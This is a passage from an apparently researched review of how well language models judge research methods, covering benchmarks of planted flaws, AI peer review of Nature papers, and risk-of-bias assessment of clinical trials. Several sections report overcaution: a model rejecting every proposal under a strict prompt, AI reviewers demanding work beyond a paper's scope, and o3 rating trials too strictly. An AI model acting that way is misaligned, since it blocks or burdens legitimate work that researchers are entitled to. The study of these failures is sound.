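Random guessing would score 50% on the last row, and the strict prompt left that row almost unchanged. GPT-5.4 went from rejecting 65% of the unsound proposals to rejecting every proposal, sound or not. The strict prompt did help Opus 4.6, which went from rejecting 28% of the unsound proposals to rejecting 72%, while still approving 66% of the sound ones. Opus 4.6 could evidently tell many sound proposals from unsound ones, but by default it approved most of the unsound ones.

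The labels are imperfect because the reviewers saw results that the models didn't. Ho and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the studies from the proposal alone. With the standard prompt, the models still approved an average of 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

Prompting models to look for flaws can also make them worse at solving sound problems. Yang and Wang retested four models with a prompt that offered "flawed" as a possible status and asked for the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones.

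### One design at a time

A referee doesn't get a sound version of the paper to compare against. In a harder test on 1,000 of the pairs, Ebadian and colleagues had models score each design on its own three times, from 0 to 100. A pair counted as correct if the original had the higher average. Opus 5 again did best, getting 68.8% of pairs right, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 67.6%.

Guessing scores 50% on this test, so the fair comparison is with Opus 5's 86–88% accuracy in single presentations, not the 77.9%. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than it had with the two designs side by side. Success on a pair in one test also correlated only weakly with success on the same pair in the other (0.17 to 0.26).

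When two designs are 98% identical, comparing them shows a model roughly where to look for the flaw. With only one design, the model has to find the bad choice in a thousand words in which everything else may be fine. Some of the drop is probably noise in the scores, since a model could notice a small flaw and still give both designs a 72. But if much of it comes from models overlooking the flaw, the builders of review systems can reasonably argue that procedure matters. A system could, for instance, draft an alternative to each important design choice and compare the two.

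Every model whose reasoning effort Ebadian and colleagues could adjust also became more accurate with more computation, though the gains shrank at the highest settings. The choice of model mattered more, because Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their highest. The test can't show whether Opus 5 knows more about methods than the other models or is better at applying the same knowledge.

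### How good is 77.9%?

Some of the planted flaws aren't flaws. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning check 210 pairs, with one person checking each pair. After adjusting for the large number of hard pairs in that sample, they estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, plus or minus about five points. Many of the edits the checkers rejected were reasonable alternatives or trade-offs.

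If all of Opus 5's correct answers were on valid pairs, its accuracy on those pairs would be 77.9 ÷ 86, or about 91%. This is a ceiling, since Opus 5 probably also picked the original in some of the invalid pairs. If it picked the original in all the invalid pairs, its accuracy on the valid pairs would be (77.9 − 14) ÷ 86, or about 74%.

Removing the easy pairs made the score lower than it would be for a random sample of such flaws. But a real proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and has no sound version to compare it with, so Ebadian and colleagues regard their figures as an optimistic estimate of performance in real oversight.

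The people who checked the pairs also found them hard. They were trained and the differences between the two texts were highlighted, but before they learned which design was the altered one, they preferred the original in only 123 of the 210 pairs (59%). They preferred the flawed design in 73 (35%) and couldn't decide in 14. Weighting their choices to match the benchmark's mix of easy and hard pairs gives about 62%, well below the strongest models' 86–88% in single presentations. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of human ability, because the first choice was mainly meant to get the checkers to engage with the designs. Still, a model that fails on such a pair doesn't necessarily know less than someone who works in machine learning.

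### Supplying the literature

If missing knowledge is the problem, giving a model the relevant papers should help. Xu and colleagues tried this on LimitGen. For each paper under review, their procedure looked up related work through the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, kept the five most similar papers, and extracted their content on methods, experiments, analysis and earlier research. People then checked how many of the planted limitations each system found.

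| System | Without related papers | With related papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.8% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| MARG (several agents) | 54.8% | 72.5% |

Xu and colleagues have some evidence that the extra text didn't help just by making the models think longer. They had GPT-4o-mini criticise real conference submissions and asked people to rate the soundness of its criticisms on a five-point scale. Of the 18 papers that the search had found, the five most similar raised the average rating by 0.77 points, while the five least similar raised it by only 0.09. The improvement therefore depended on what the papers contained, which makes this the clearest sign in any of these studies that models lacked knowledge.

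GPT-4o and MARG gained far more from similar papers than the weaker models did, so a model also has to be good enough to use the papers it is given. LimitGen suits this kind of help because several of its limitation types, such as too few baselines or inappropriate datasets, are departures from what other groups in the area do, which similar papers show.

Xu and colleagues also ran a small trial outside their own area. When given related papers, GPT-4o found eight of 16 planted limitations in biomedical papers, compared with five without them, and nine of 16 in computer networking papers, compared with six. The improvement is encouraging, but three more limitations in each field could easily be luck.

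All of these models date from 2024. In the more recent *SoundnessBench*, a system that consulted the literature before judging proposals still approved unsound ones too readily. That makes sense if the main difficulty was judging how serious a problem was once the model had noticed it, since related papers may show that other groups take the same shortcut without showing how much it distorts their results.

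Whether retrieval helps also depends on how the documents are chosen. LimitGen retrieved papers similar to the one under review. For the invented X-ray study, this would mostly return other studies of X-ray classifiers, which would help only if one of them mentioned the tubes. A radiology textbook would be more useful, but the model would have to recognize that it needed one.

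## Does sound method depend on the field?

A model could learn about chest tubes from a radiology textbook, but the book probably wouldn't cover which shortcuts radiologists tolerate in a first study of a new classifier, or whether they are right to tolerate them. The best evidence on whether models know such things comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms of papers in their own subfields, some written by human referees and some by models.

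### How the scientists rated the criticisms

The 82 papers all appeared in *Nature* or one of its sister journals, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the referees' reports, and the authors had posted their pre-review manuscripts, so the models could read the same versions as the referees. The sample has 38 papers from the physical sciences, 30 from the biological sciences and 14 from the health sciences.

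GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the papers as agents. Each had the manuscript, its figures, and any supplementary files and submitted code. Each could also run commands, edit files, keep a task list and search the web, although Kim and colleagues blocked the publisher's sites to keep the models from finding the published paper or the referees' reports. Each model was prompted to give at most five criticisms, most significant first, with supporting quotations, and to explain where the authors fell short of common practice in their field. The models therefore had reason to consider the field's norms and could look them up.

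Kim and colleagues split every review into review items, each a single criticism of one aspect of the paper. A scientist who knew the subfield then gave each item up to three ratings:

1. **Correctness.** Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt meant "not correct".
2. **Significance**, only for correct items. The scientist chose between significant, marginally significant (typos, for example) and not significant.
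3. **Evidence**, only for correct items of at least marginal significance. Do the quotations or reasoning support the point well enough?

An item is "fully positive" if it is correct, significant and well supported. The counts below show where items dropped out. (They are counts of ratings, so an item that two scientists rated appears twice.)

| | Best-rated human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 1,139 | 442 |
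| Correct | 1,066 | 384 |
| Correct and significant | 570 | 260 |
| Fully positive | 544 | 259 |

Almost no criticisms failed on evidence alone. Most of the human criticisms that failed did so at the second step, where nearly half of the correct ones were minor.

Second scientists rated 908 of the items. The pairs agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time and about evidence 88.0% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who call nearly everything correct will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

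κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For correctness, κ is only 0.28, which implies that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a related measure whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one answer dominates. The AC1 for correctness is 0.82.

Arguments about a field's norms are mostly arguments about significance, and the two scientists often disagreed about significance even though both were qualified to judge the same paper. When both had called an item correct, they gave it the same level of significance only 59.9% of the time, and neither measure of agreement was high (κ = 0.31, AC1 = 0.44).

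### More good criticisms, and more wrong ones

After rating the items, each scientist picked the paper's best and worst human reviews. The percentages below are averages across papers. The significance scale runs from 0 to 2.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
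| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a clearly larger share of fully positive items than the best human reviewer, although 14% of its criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% of the human's. Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from the best human on the combined measure, and all three models scored higher than the worst human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human review for 48.6% of papers, and Claude's and Gemini's for about 30%.

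These are strong results for models that are now about a year old, but the five-item limit makes them harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the models, but it seems to raise their share of good criticisms. A model that may name only five problems leaves out typos, whereas a referee is supposed to mention them, and the rating scheme counts them as marginal. In absolute numbers, the best-rated humans supplied about twice as many fully positive criticisms as GPT-5.2 did. A fairer test would have asked each referee for the five problems that mattered most.

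The scientists also knew which reviews came from models. Only the models had to attach quotations to every point, which probably helped their ratings for evidence. The ratings sometimes measured something other than what their names suggest. One scientist called the claims in a criticism of a 2022 paper "actually fine" but marked the criticism "not correct" because it relied on work published two years after the paper. The significance question asks whether a point is constructive, so an accurate objection that the authors can't do anything about may score badly.

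### What specialists complained about

The scientists could add comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of these into 16 types of weakness in the AI reviews. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of the field's norms.

One of the papers came from LHCb, a particle-physics experiment at the CERN laboratory. The physicists counted particles by fitting curves to data, with some features of the curves fixed in advance from simulations. GPT-5.2 objected that the paper neither listed the fixed values nor released enough material for an outsider to repeat the fit. The specialist agreed but called the criticism irrelevant to this paper, explaining that the collaboration keeps such material inside CERN and nobody expects the authors to publish it except in special cases.

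According to Kim and colleagues, the model's criticism is typically accurate by a standard that ignores discipline, but the model treats something normal in the field as a serious gap. Their published list of comments supports this. In about 20 of the 54 comments, the specialist says outright that the model has a point before explaining why it shouldn't count for much.

The 54 comments concern 31 of the 82 papers, in subjects as different as astronomy, genomics and electrochemistry. The count is rough because commenting was optional and one specialist's remark about all three models appears three times.

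Part of the explanation may be how models learn. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) points out that journals choose reviewers from a particular community of researchers, while language models train on enormous collections of text from many sources. Asking a model to think like an expert doesn't obviously fix this. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) gave a model a prompt that stressed what expert reviewers care about, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence fits the claims. On ICLR 2025 submissions, the prompt closed some of the gaps between the model's reviews and human ones, but it mostly exaggerated the model's existing tendencies, such as arguing formally.

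In another 46 comments, specialists criticized demands as too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In a study of bacterial communities, the researchers kept adding the invading species throughout the experiment. GPT-5.2 asked for a parallel experiment in which the invader was added only once. Kim and colleagues estimated that this would have roughly doubled the laboratory work. The specialist thought the request was too harsh because the researchers hadn't claimed that their result was universal.

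In 37 comments, specialists pointed out that the paper contained something the model had called missing. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China ignored a known bias in climate models, which tend to underestimate fine particles there. The paper had an equation for correcting this bias, with eight lines of explanation. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote that an MRI paper didn't describe its imaging methods, apparently because the description had no subheading.

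These are reading errors. Kim and colleagues attribute them to details lost when an agent has too much to keep in view and summarises its earlier work. That is plausible for the air-pollution paper but doesn't obviously explain the missing subheading. Either way, more knowledge of climate science or MRI wouldn't have helped, so a builder of review systems can fairly treat these errors as problems of procedure.

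### What the models did know

Kim and colleagues also classified 132 comments as describing strengths, and these are evidence against the view that the models simply lack knowledge of the field. The largest group, 45 comments, praised statistical and methodological rigour, while 28 praised the models for reading the code and 27 for technical depth specific to the field.

In a paper on predicting which proteins interact, GPT-5.2 found that the researchers had used their test data to choose which version of their model to keep, so the reported accuracy was too high. The specialist confirmed this from the code. In a paper about a wireless health-monitoring patch, Gemini 3.0 Pro found that the submitted code paused for half a second after each reading, although the paper claimed up to 800 readings per second. The specialist wrote that if the team really used that code, the paper's core data are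 wrong.

A good programmer could have caught both, but the chemistry example is harder to dismiss. A paper claimed "stereo-controlled" changes to complicated drugs, meaning that the reaction favours one spatial arrangement of the atoms over its mirror image or other variants. GPT-5.2 objected that the paper never reported the proportions of the different arrangements, so the claim had no support. The specialist agreed, named a compound for which this mattered, and noted that no human referee had mentioned the omission.

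The same models could identify what evidence "stereo-controlled" requires, but not what CERN physicists leave out of their papers. A likely reason is that chemists constantly write down the evidence for stereo-control, because every paper that claims it has to support it. Authors seldom explain an omission that all their readers would also make. This fits Gilestro's view that models reflect the literature, although the literature contains a good deal of field knowledge.

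A lack of available knowledge doesn't explain every complaint about norms. GPT-5.2 also questioned the use of sPlot, a statistical technique for separating signal from background in particle physics. The specialist said the technique is common and appears in many publications. A model with web search could have found that out, so GPT-5.2 either didn't look or didn't give the information enough weight.

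### When a field accepts a flaw

Kim and colleagues count a reviewer's ignorance of a field's norms as a weakness, but it could equally be a strength. An outsider who doesn't know that everyone in the field skips a control may be the only person who asks for it.

There are good reasons to defer to the field. Researchers have usually tried the obvious improvements, and a practice that looks careless to outsiders may survive because it rarely changes the answer. Some general standards also don't suit every kind of study. A request for every fitting script and parameter suits a computational paper, but one specialist who saw it in a review of a noisy optical experiment asked what else the authors could have done. Reviewers also ask for different things in different fields. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) found that referees' requests required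 more work from authors in engineering and medicine than in sociology or geology. An editor who wants a useful report has to work within these expectations.

But whole fields have been wrong about their methods. One large replication project in psychology reproduced only 36% of the results it tested, though referees had accepted the original studies as normal work. Some of the specialists in the Kim study hardly defend the norms they cite. One dismissed a criticism by saying that the machine-learning community no longer cares much about statistical rigour. Another called a practice "Unfortunately, still common for physics community."

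The comments filed under "norms" give very different reasons for rejecting a criticism, and it helps to take the reasons one at a time.

Sometimes the specialist knows a fact that makes the objection wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 worried that dust might have distorted estimates for some extremely distant galaxies, which astronomers see as they were early in the universe's history. The specialist replied that so much dust could not physically have existed that early. If that's right, the method was sound and Claude was mistaken.

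Sometimes a better method isn't possible. Claude also criticised a study for lacking recordings from inside healthy people's brains, and the specialist answered that no ethics committee would allow them. The authors aren't at fault for the gap, but their evidence is no stronger for that, and a paper should claim less when a comparison is impossible. A reviewer shouldn't demand the recordings, but is right to point out what the study can't show without them.

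Sometimes the only reason given for a method is that everyone in the field uses it. An author can learn from this what will get published, but not whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

One ecology paper used statistical models of farming and wildlife to project species losses of up to 89%. The models' main factors, such as crop yield, explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in the data, and Claude Opus 4.5 thought this too weak a basis for global projections. The specialist replied that the AI didn't understand "how hard ecology is" and that 36% was impressive.

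Both could be right. Explaining 36% of the variation in such messy data may be a fine achievement, and a study with enough sites can estimate an average effect well even when individual sites vary widely. But the difficulty of ecology doesn't make a projection more certain, and the reply doesn't address the models that explain only about 5%.

The standard for a sound method is the same in every field, but whether a method meets it depends on facts about the field, such as how much dust there was or how often a shortcut changes the result. A method isn't sound just because it is customary. Many of the 54 comments don't include enough detail to show whether the custom was based on such a fact.

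The study alone also can't settle whether sound method depends on the field, because the judges belonged to the fields they were judging. If a flawed practice were common in a field and a model flagged it, researchers in that field would probably rate the model lower. The low agreement about significance also suggests that a field's members don't share a single standard for what they accept.

Teaching models more about a field's norms could therefore make them worse at judging its methods. In Tampered ML, models already excused planted flaws as common practice. A reviewer should know the reason for a norm and still object when that reason doesn't apply.

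### How much should one reviewer find?

Kim and colleagues turned their ratings into PeerReview Bench, a test that uses 78 of the papers and needs no new scientists. Recall is the share of the human referees' fully positive criticisms that the AI review also makes. Precision is the share of the AI review's own criticisms that a model judge rates fully positive. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

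| Model | Criticisms per paper | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.6 | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6 |

Recall below 40% is less poor than it looks, because human referees also miss most of each other's criticisms. For the average paper in the study, one referee's report contained 25.8% of another's criticisms. An AI review contained 27.1%, with about half as many items as a typical human review. Kim and colleagues write of a substantial gap from the human ceiling, but a perfect score on PeerReview Bench would mean making every good point that two or three specialists made between them, which no single specialist does.

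The two kinds of figure aren't quite comparable, because the benchmark keeps only the best human criticisms and models match those more often. By a slightly different calculation, one AI review covered 26.9% of all human items but 36.3% of the fully positive ones. If humans also agree more about the important points, a human might score in the thirties on the benchmark too. Kim and colleagues could test this by scoring each referee against the others.

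The 25.8% is itself uncertain. Comparing every pair of criticisms by hand would have taken far too long, so GPT-5.4 decided whether two items made the same point about the same part of the paper. In a trial on 164 pairs with known answers, it wrongly matched three of the 94 that were different, or 3.2%. Real matches between two human reviews are so rare that even this small error matters. Kim and colleagues corrected for it with

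true rate = (observed rate − 0.032) ÷ 0.840

where 0.840 allows for the matches that GPT-5.4 missed as well. About 6% of the pairs from two different human reviewers looked like matches, and the correction cuts that to 3.4%. Nearly half of the apparent overlap thus disappears on the strength of three mistakes, and none of the trial pairs compared two human reviews. It seems safe to conclude that referees mostly raise different points, but not to rely on the decimal places.

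The five-item limit also lowers recall. Together, the human reports on a paper contain about ten fully positive criticisms, so a five-item review could rarely match many more than half of them. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms, it made 7.4 on average, and its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3%. Its precision also rose slightly, to 95.5%, which suggests that the extra criticisms weren't padding.

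The precision scores look inflated, so that result doesn't settle the worry that the limit made the models look better than they are. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the benchmark's judge gives the same model 88.9%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures are 53.1% and 75.5%. The reviews came from separate runs, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 20 points. In trials, the best model judges agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other, but a judge can do that and still be too lenient if most of its mistakes are to accept bad criticisms. Kim and colleagues list leniency towards technically detailed criticisms among the judge's failings, and the specialists had complained about detailed criticisms that misjudge the field.

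Three AI reviews together covered 46.3% of the human criticisms, although they commented on 83.0% of the same parts of the papers. About 21% of pairs of items from different models made the same point. About a quarter of the AI items matched nothing in any human report, and 81.8% of those were correct. An editor who adds one AI review to a panel therefore gains new and mostly valid points. A second and third add fewer, and if models share a blind spot about a field's norms, the extra reviews probably won't correct it.

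### Differences between disciplines

None of this shows whether models judge some fields better than others. Kim and colleagues pool all the disciplines in their main results, and their sample is too small to divide by field, with seven papers in neuroscience, three in ecology and one in oncology. They estimate that roughly a quarter of the variation in ratings lies between papers rather than within them. Differences between fields can account for only part of that quarter, because papers also differ in quality and scientists in strictness. But this estimate concerns how well criticisms scored overall, and models could still trail humans by more in one field than in another.

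*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares disciplines using a benchmark of 240 papers from 17 fields. In one task, a model works through a paper step by step and gives it an overall score from 1 to 10. The table shows the average gap between the models' scores and the human reviewers' scores, so lower is better.

| Model | AI | Natural sciences | Engineering | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
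| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.08 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.32 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 4.46 | 5.67 | 3.67 | 4.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.62 | 6.33 | 4.33 | 4.50 |

All four models did worse in the natural sciences than in AI, as one would expect if they know AI research best. But three of the four did better in engineering than in AI, which doesn't fit that explanation.

Both patterns are weak evidence. Every average for the natural sciences and engineering is a whole number or an exact third, so each probably rests on a handful of papers. The papers come from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, and the journal's reports don't normally include scores. The "natural science" papers in this table are therefore probably machine-learning papers about physics or chemistry, reviewed by machine-learning researchers. An overall score also mixes soundness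 with novelty and importance, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

*Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) cites a study by Thelwall that is also limited to overall quality. ChatGPT-4o scored research from many disciplines, and its scores tracked citations much more closely in some fields than in others. But citations are a poor measure of whether a method is sound.

AAAI-26 participants also complained of shallow domain understanding, even though the papers were about AI, the field that models should know best. This is weak evidence that having plenty of published text about a field doesn't remove the problem.

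### The same flaw in two fields

A direct test would put the same type of flaw into papers from a well-documented field and an obscure one. The flaw could be a shortcut like the chest tubes, where a consequence of the diagnosis gives the answer away. Radiologists have written about such shortcuts in X-ray collections. A researcher could plant the equivalent in a study that classifies, say, recordings from an instrument that only a dozen laboratories use. If models caught the flaw about equally often in both fields, they would be relying mostly on general knowledge of methods. If they caught it only in the X-ray study, they would have needed the field's literature.

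Specialists in each field should also supply some decoys, meaning practices that break a general rule but that they can show to be harmless. To show this, they would have to rerun the analysis following the rule and find that the conclusion still holds, not just report that everyone breaks it. If the conclusion didn't hold, the practice would move to the list of real flaws.

Models would then review every paper twice, once as usual and once with a page of notes from a specialist on what the field accepts and why. Statisticians and other outsiders should do the same. If the notes stopped a model from objecting to the decoys but it still caught the real flaws, it had lacked knowledge that a journal could easily provide. If it stopped objecting to the real flaws as well, it had only learned to defer to the notes.

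## Can a formal checklist stand in for field knowledge?

If written rules can replace expertise anywhere, it should be in judging clinical trials. Medical researchers have spent decades writing checklists of questions about the ways a trial can go wrong. In Tampered ML, models did better when given the type of flaw to look for, and a checklist gives them every type in turn.

Researchers mostly use these checklists in systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question and often pool their results. Reviewers assess each trial's risk of bias, which is the risk that the way it was run or analysed pushed its result away from the truth in one direction. Recruiting more patients reduces errors due to chance but not bias. Reviewers call it a "risk" because they can rarely tell whether a weakness in a trial changed the result.

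### From signalling questions to a verdict

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, introduced its first risk-of-bias tool in 2008 and a revised version, RoB 2, in 2019. According to Cochrane, assessors apply RoB 2 to a specific result, not to the whole trial. This makes sense because researchers can count deaths reliably but measure pain badly in the same trial.

RoB 2 has five domains:

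- **Randomisation:** did chance alone decide who got which treatment?
- **Deviations from the intended treatment:** did patients or doctors change the care because of the trial, and did the researchers analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to?
- **Missing outcome data:** did the researchers lose track of patients in a way that could distort the result?
- **Measurement of the outcome:** could knowing who got the treatment have influenced the measurements?
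- **Selection of the reported result:** did the authors choose the most favourable of several measurements or analyses?

Each domain has a few "signalling questions", with 22 in total in the version one benchmark uses. The assessor answers "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and some questions apply only after certain answers. An algorithm then proposes a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" for the domain. The overall rating is the worst of the five domain ratings, except that "some concerns" in several domains can add up to "high risk". Assessors can override the algorithm if they give a reason, as Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*.

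### Forty missing patients

In an invented trial, researchers assign 200 people with schizophrenia at random to a new drug or a placebo and score their symptoms after 12 weeks. Only 160 people attend the final appointment, 80 from each group. The paper describes the other 40 as "lost to follow-up" and compares the average scores of those who came. An assessor would work through the missing-data domain like this:

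| Question, in short | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the researchers have the outcome for nearly everyone? | No | The paper |
| Is there evidence that the gaps didn't bias the result? | No | The paper, plus general methods knowledge |
| Could people's absence depend on how ill they were? | Yes | Mostly common sense |
| Is it likely that it did? | Probably yes | Knowledge of schizophrenia |

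Answering "probably yes" to the last question makes the domain high risk, while "probably no" leaves it at some concerns. Psychiatrists know that people whose symptoms persist are more likely to drop out of a trial. Each group lost 20 people, but people on the placebo may have left because they were still ill, and people on the drug because of its side effects. Someone who didn't know how symptoms affect dropout might reason that the equal losses cancel out.

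The checklist requires the assessor to consider why participants dropped out, which a referee writing an ordinary report might forget to do, but it doesn't contain the answer. A model may be able to answer anyway, since psychiatrists have written about dropout at length.

Assessors also disagreed about missing data in a real comparison. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared assessments of the same 50 trials by OpenAI's o3 and a panel of three people. The panel rated two trials at high risk of bias overall that o3 rated at low risk. In both trials, the panel and o3 differed only on the missing data domain.

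### Models against trained assessors

Early results depended heavily on which risk-of-bias tool the model applied. In *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024), Lai and colleagues used a structured prompt to have ChatGPT and Claude assess 30 trials. Accuracy was above 85%, but they used a modified version of the older Cochrane tool, which relies on finding explicit statements in the text. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (2025), Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues tested the model on 100 trials with the newer RoB 2. According to their supplement, *Claude 2 for RoB 2 assessment*, it detected only 5% of the trials that Cochrane's authors had rated high risk overall.

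Three studies from 2026 used newer models:

- Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3 and Gemini Flash 2.0 on 100 trials with each Cochrane tool. They adapted Lai's prompt and supplied the trial's protocol, the plan written in advance, when they could get it.
- Gandhi and colleagues also built on Lai's prompt, adding the RoB 2 guidance. They compared o3 with their own panel and with the ratings in 50 published reviews.
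- Nagao and Kawakita (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias*, put the full RoB 2 algorithm in their prompt and tested three models on 180 trials from reviews in an obstetrics journal.

All three report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Gandhi and colleagues use a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses. On the overall rating, o3 and the panel agreed exactly on 23 trials, differed by one step on another 23, and were at opposite ends of the scale on four. With half credit for one step, that is 34.5 out of 50, or 69.0%. Two assessors who gave each rating as often as o3 and the panel did, but at random, would score 59.7%. So

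κ = (0.690 − 0.597) ÷ (1 − 0.597) = 0.23.

| Who is compared | Trials | Tool | Exact agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and published reviews (Nyrhi and colleagues) | 100 | Older tool | – | 0.36 |
| o3 and published reviews (Nyrhi and colleagues) | 100 | RoB 2 | – | 0.06 |
| o3 and published reviews (Gandhi and colleagues) | 50 | RoB 2 | 36% | 0.14 |
| o3 and the panel (Gandhi and colleagues) | 50 | RoB 2 | 46% | 0.23 |
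| ChatGPT-5 and published reviews (Nagao and Kawakita) | 180 | RoB 2 | 60–62% | 0.36–0.40 |
| Published reviews and the panel (Gandhi and colleagues) | 50 | RoB 2 | 54% | 0.36 |
| Panel members with each other (Gandhi and colleagues) | 50 | RoB 2 | 70% | 0.56 |

The last two rows show how much people disagree, and other estimates of their agreement are lower still. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, cites a study in which experienced reviewers reached a κ of only 0.16 on the overall RoB 2 rating. By that standard, ChatGPT-5 agrees with published reviews about as well as one team of people agrees with another. This is partly due to progress between models, since ChatGPT-4o agreed with the reviews on only 45% of the same trials.

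But human agreement is a low standard here. The same three panel members assessed trials from many branches of medicine, so they were often outside their own field too. A model that matched them perfectly would have shown that it could use the tool as well as a trained generalist.

o3 also rated more of Gandhi's trials high risk (34%) than the panel (22%) or the published reviews (12%) did. It still missed six of the 11 trials that the panel rated high risk. Two of the six were the missing-data cases, and in three others the panel had combined "some concerns" ratings from several domains into a high-risk rating.

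The prompt may explain some of this strictness. Gandhi and colleagues told o3 to rely only on reported information and not to extrapolate or speculate. But RoB 2 includes the answers "probably yes" and "probably no" so that assessors can make reasonable inferences when a paper leaves out details. A psychiatrist who followed o3's instructions would have had to ignore what she knew about dropout.

### Why the tool and the domain matter

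With the same four models, Nyrhi and colleagues found κ values of 0.27 to 0.39 on the older tool and 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2. Part of the gap arises because the older tool's figure covers seven domain ratings, while the RoB 2 figure covers only the overall verdict, which a disagreement about one domain can change.

The older tool also lets an assessor answer "unclear" when a paper doesn't describe, say, how the researchers concealed the treatment assignments, while RoB 2 requires a judgement about what probably happened and whether it mattered. When Nyrhi and colleagues repeated the assessments, the models' agreement with their own first answers was also lower on RoB 2, at 0.34 to 0.52 compared with 0.47 to 0.71 on the older tool.

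A simpler tool seems to help people as well. *Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT* reports that human reviewers using ROBUST-RCT, a newer tool with six core items, reached a κ of 0.49 before discussing their answers, which is higher than most published figures for RoB 2.

Agreement also varies between domains:

| RoB 2 domain | o3 and the panel (κ) | Published reviews and the panel (κ) | ChatGPT-5 and published reviews (exact agreement) |
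|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.43 | 0.63 | 76% |
| Deviations from treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 | 69% |
| Missing data | 0.36 | 0.31 | 80% |
| Measurement | 0.29 | 0.12 | 76% |
| Selective reporting | 0.37 | 0.22 | 47–51% |

The first two columns come from Gandhi and colleagues and the last from Nagao and Kawakita. In three of the five domains, o3 was closer to the panel than the published reviews were, though with 50 trials the differences could easily be chance. People agree most easily on randomisation, probably because trial reports usually describe it. Deviations from treatment are harder to agree on because the assessor has to judge whether a change in care was part of normal practice or happened because of the trial, which often takes clinical knowledge.

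Selective reporting is difficult for a different reason. An assessor has to compare the paper with the plan the researchers registered beforehand, because the paper alone can't show which outcomes they dropped. Nagao and Kawakita suspect that their models did badly because they couldn't check trial registries. Gandhi's o3 had web access and did better. But lack of access doesn't fully explain the poor results. When a protocol was missing, Nyrhi and colleagues substituted the human rating for this domain, and o3's overall κ stayed almost the same, at 0.05. They concluded that the models were mainly too strict.

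### Letting software apply the rules

Turning answers to the signalling questions into a rating takes no medical knowledge. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated answering from rating. For 201 trials with expert RoB 2 ratings, they asked models to answer the questions and also to rate each domain directly. They then applied Cochrane's rules to the answers and checked whether the resulting ratings or the direct ones matched the experts' more often.

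| Model | Its direct verdict | Rules applied to its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 34.9% | 58.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 70.8% |

When software applied the rules for combining answers, Llama 4 Maverick did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's individual answers had been reasonable, but it had made mistakes in combining them, which a few lines of ordinary code largely fixed.

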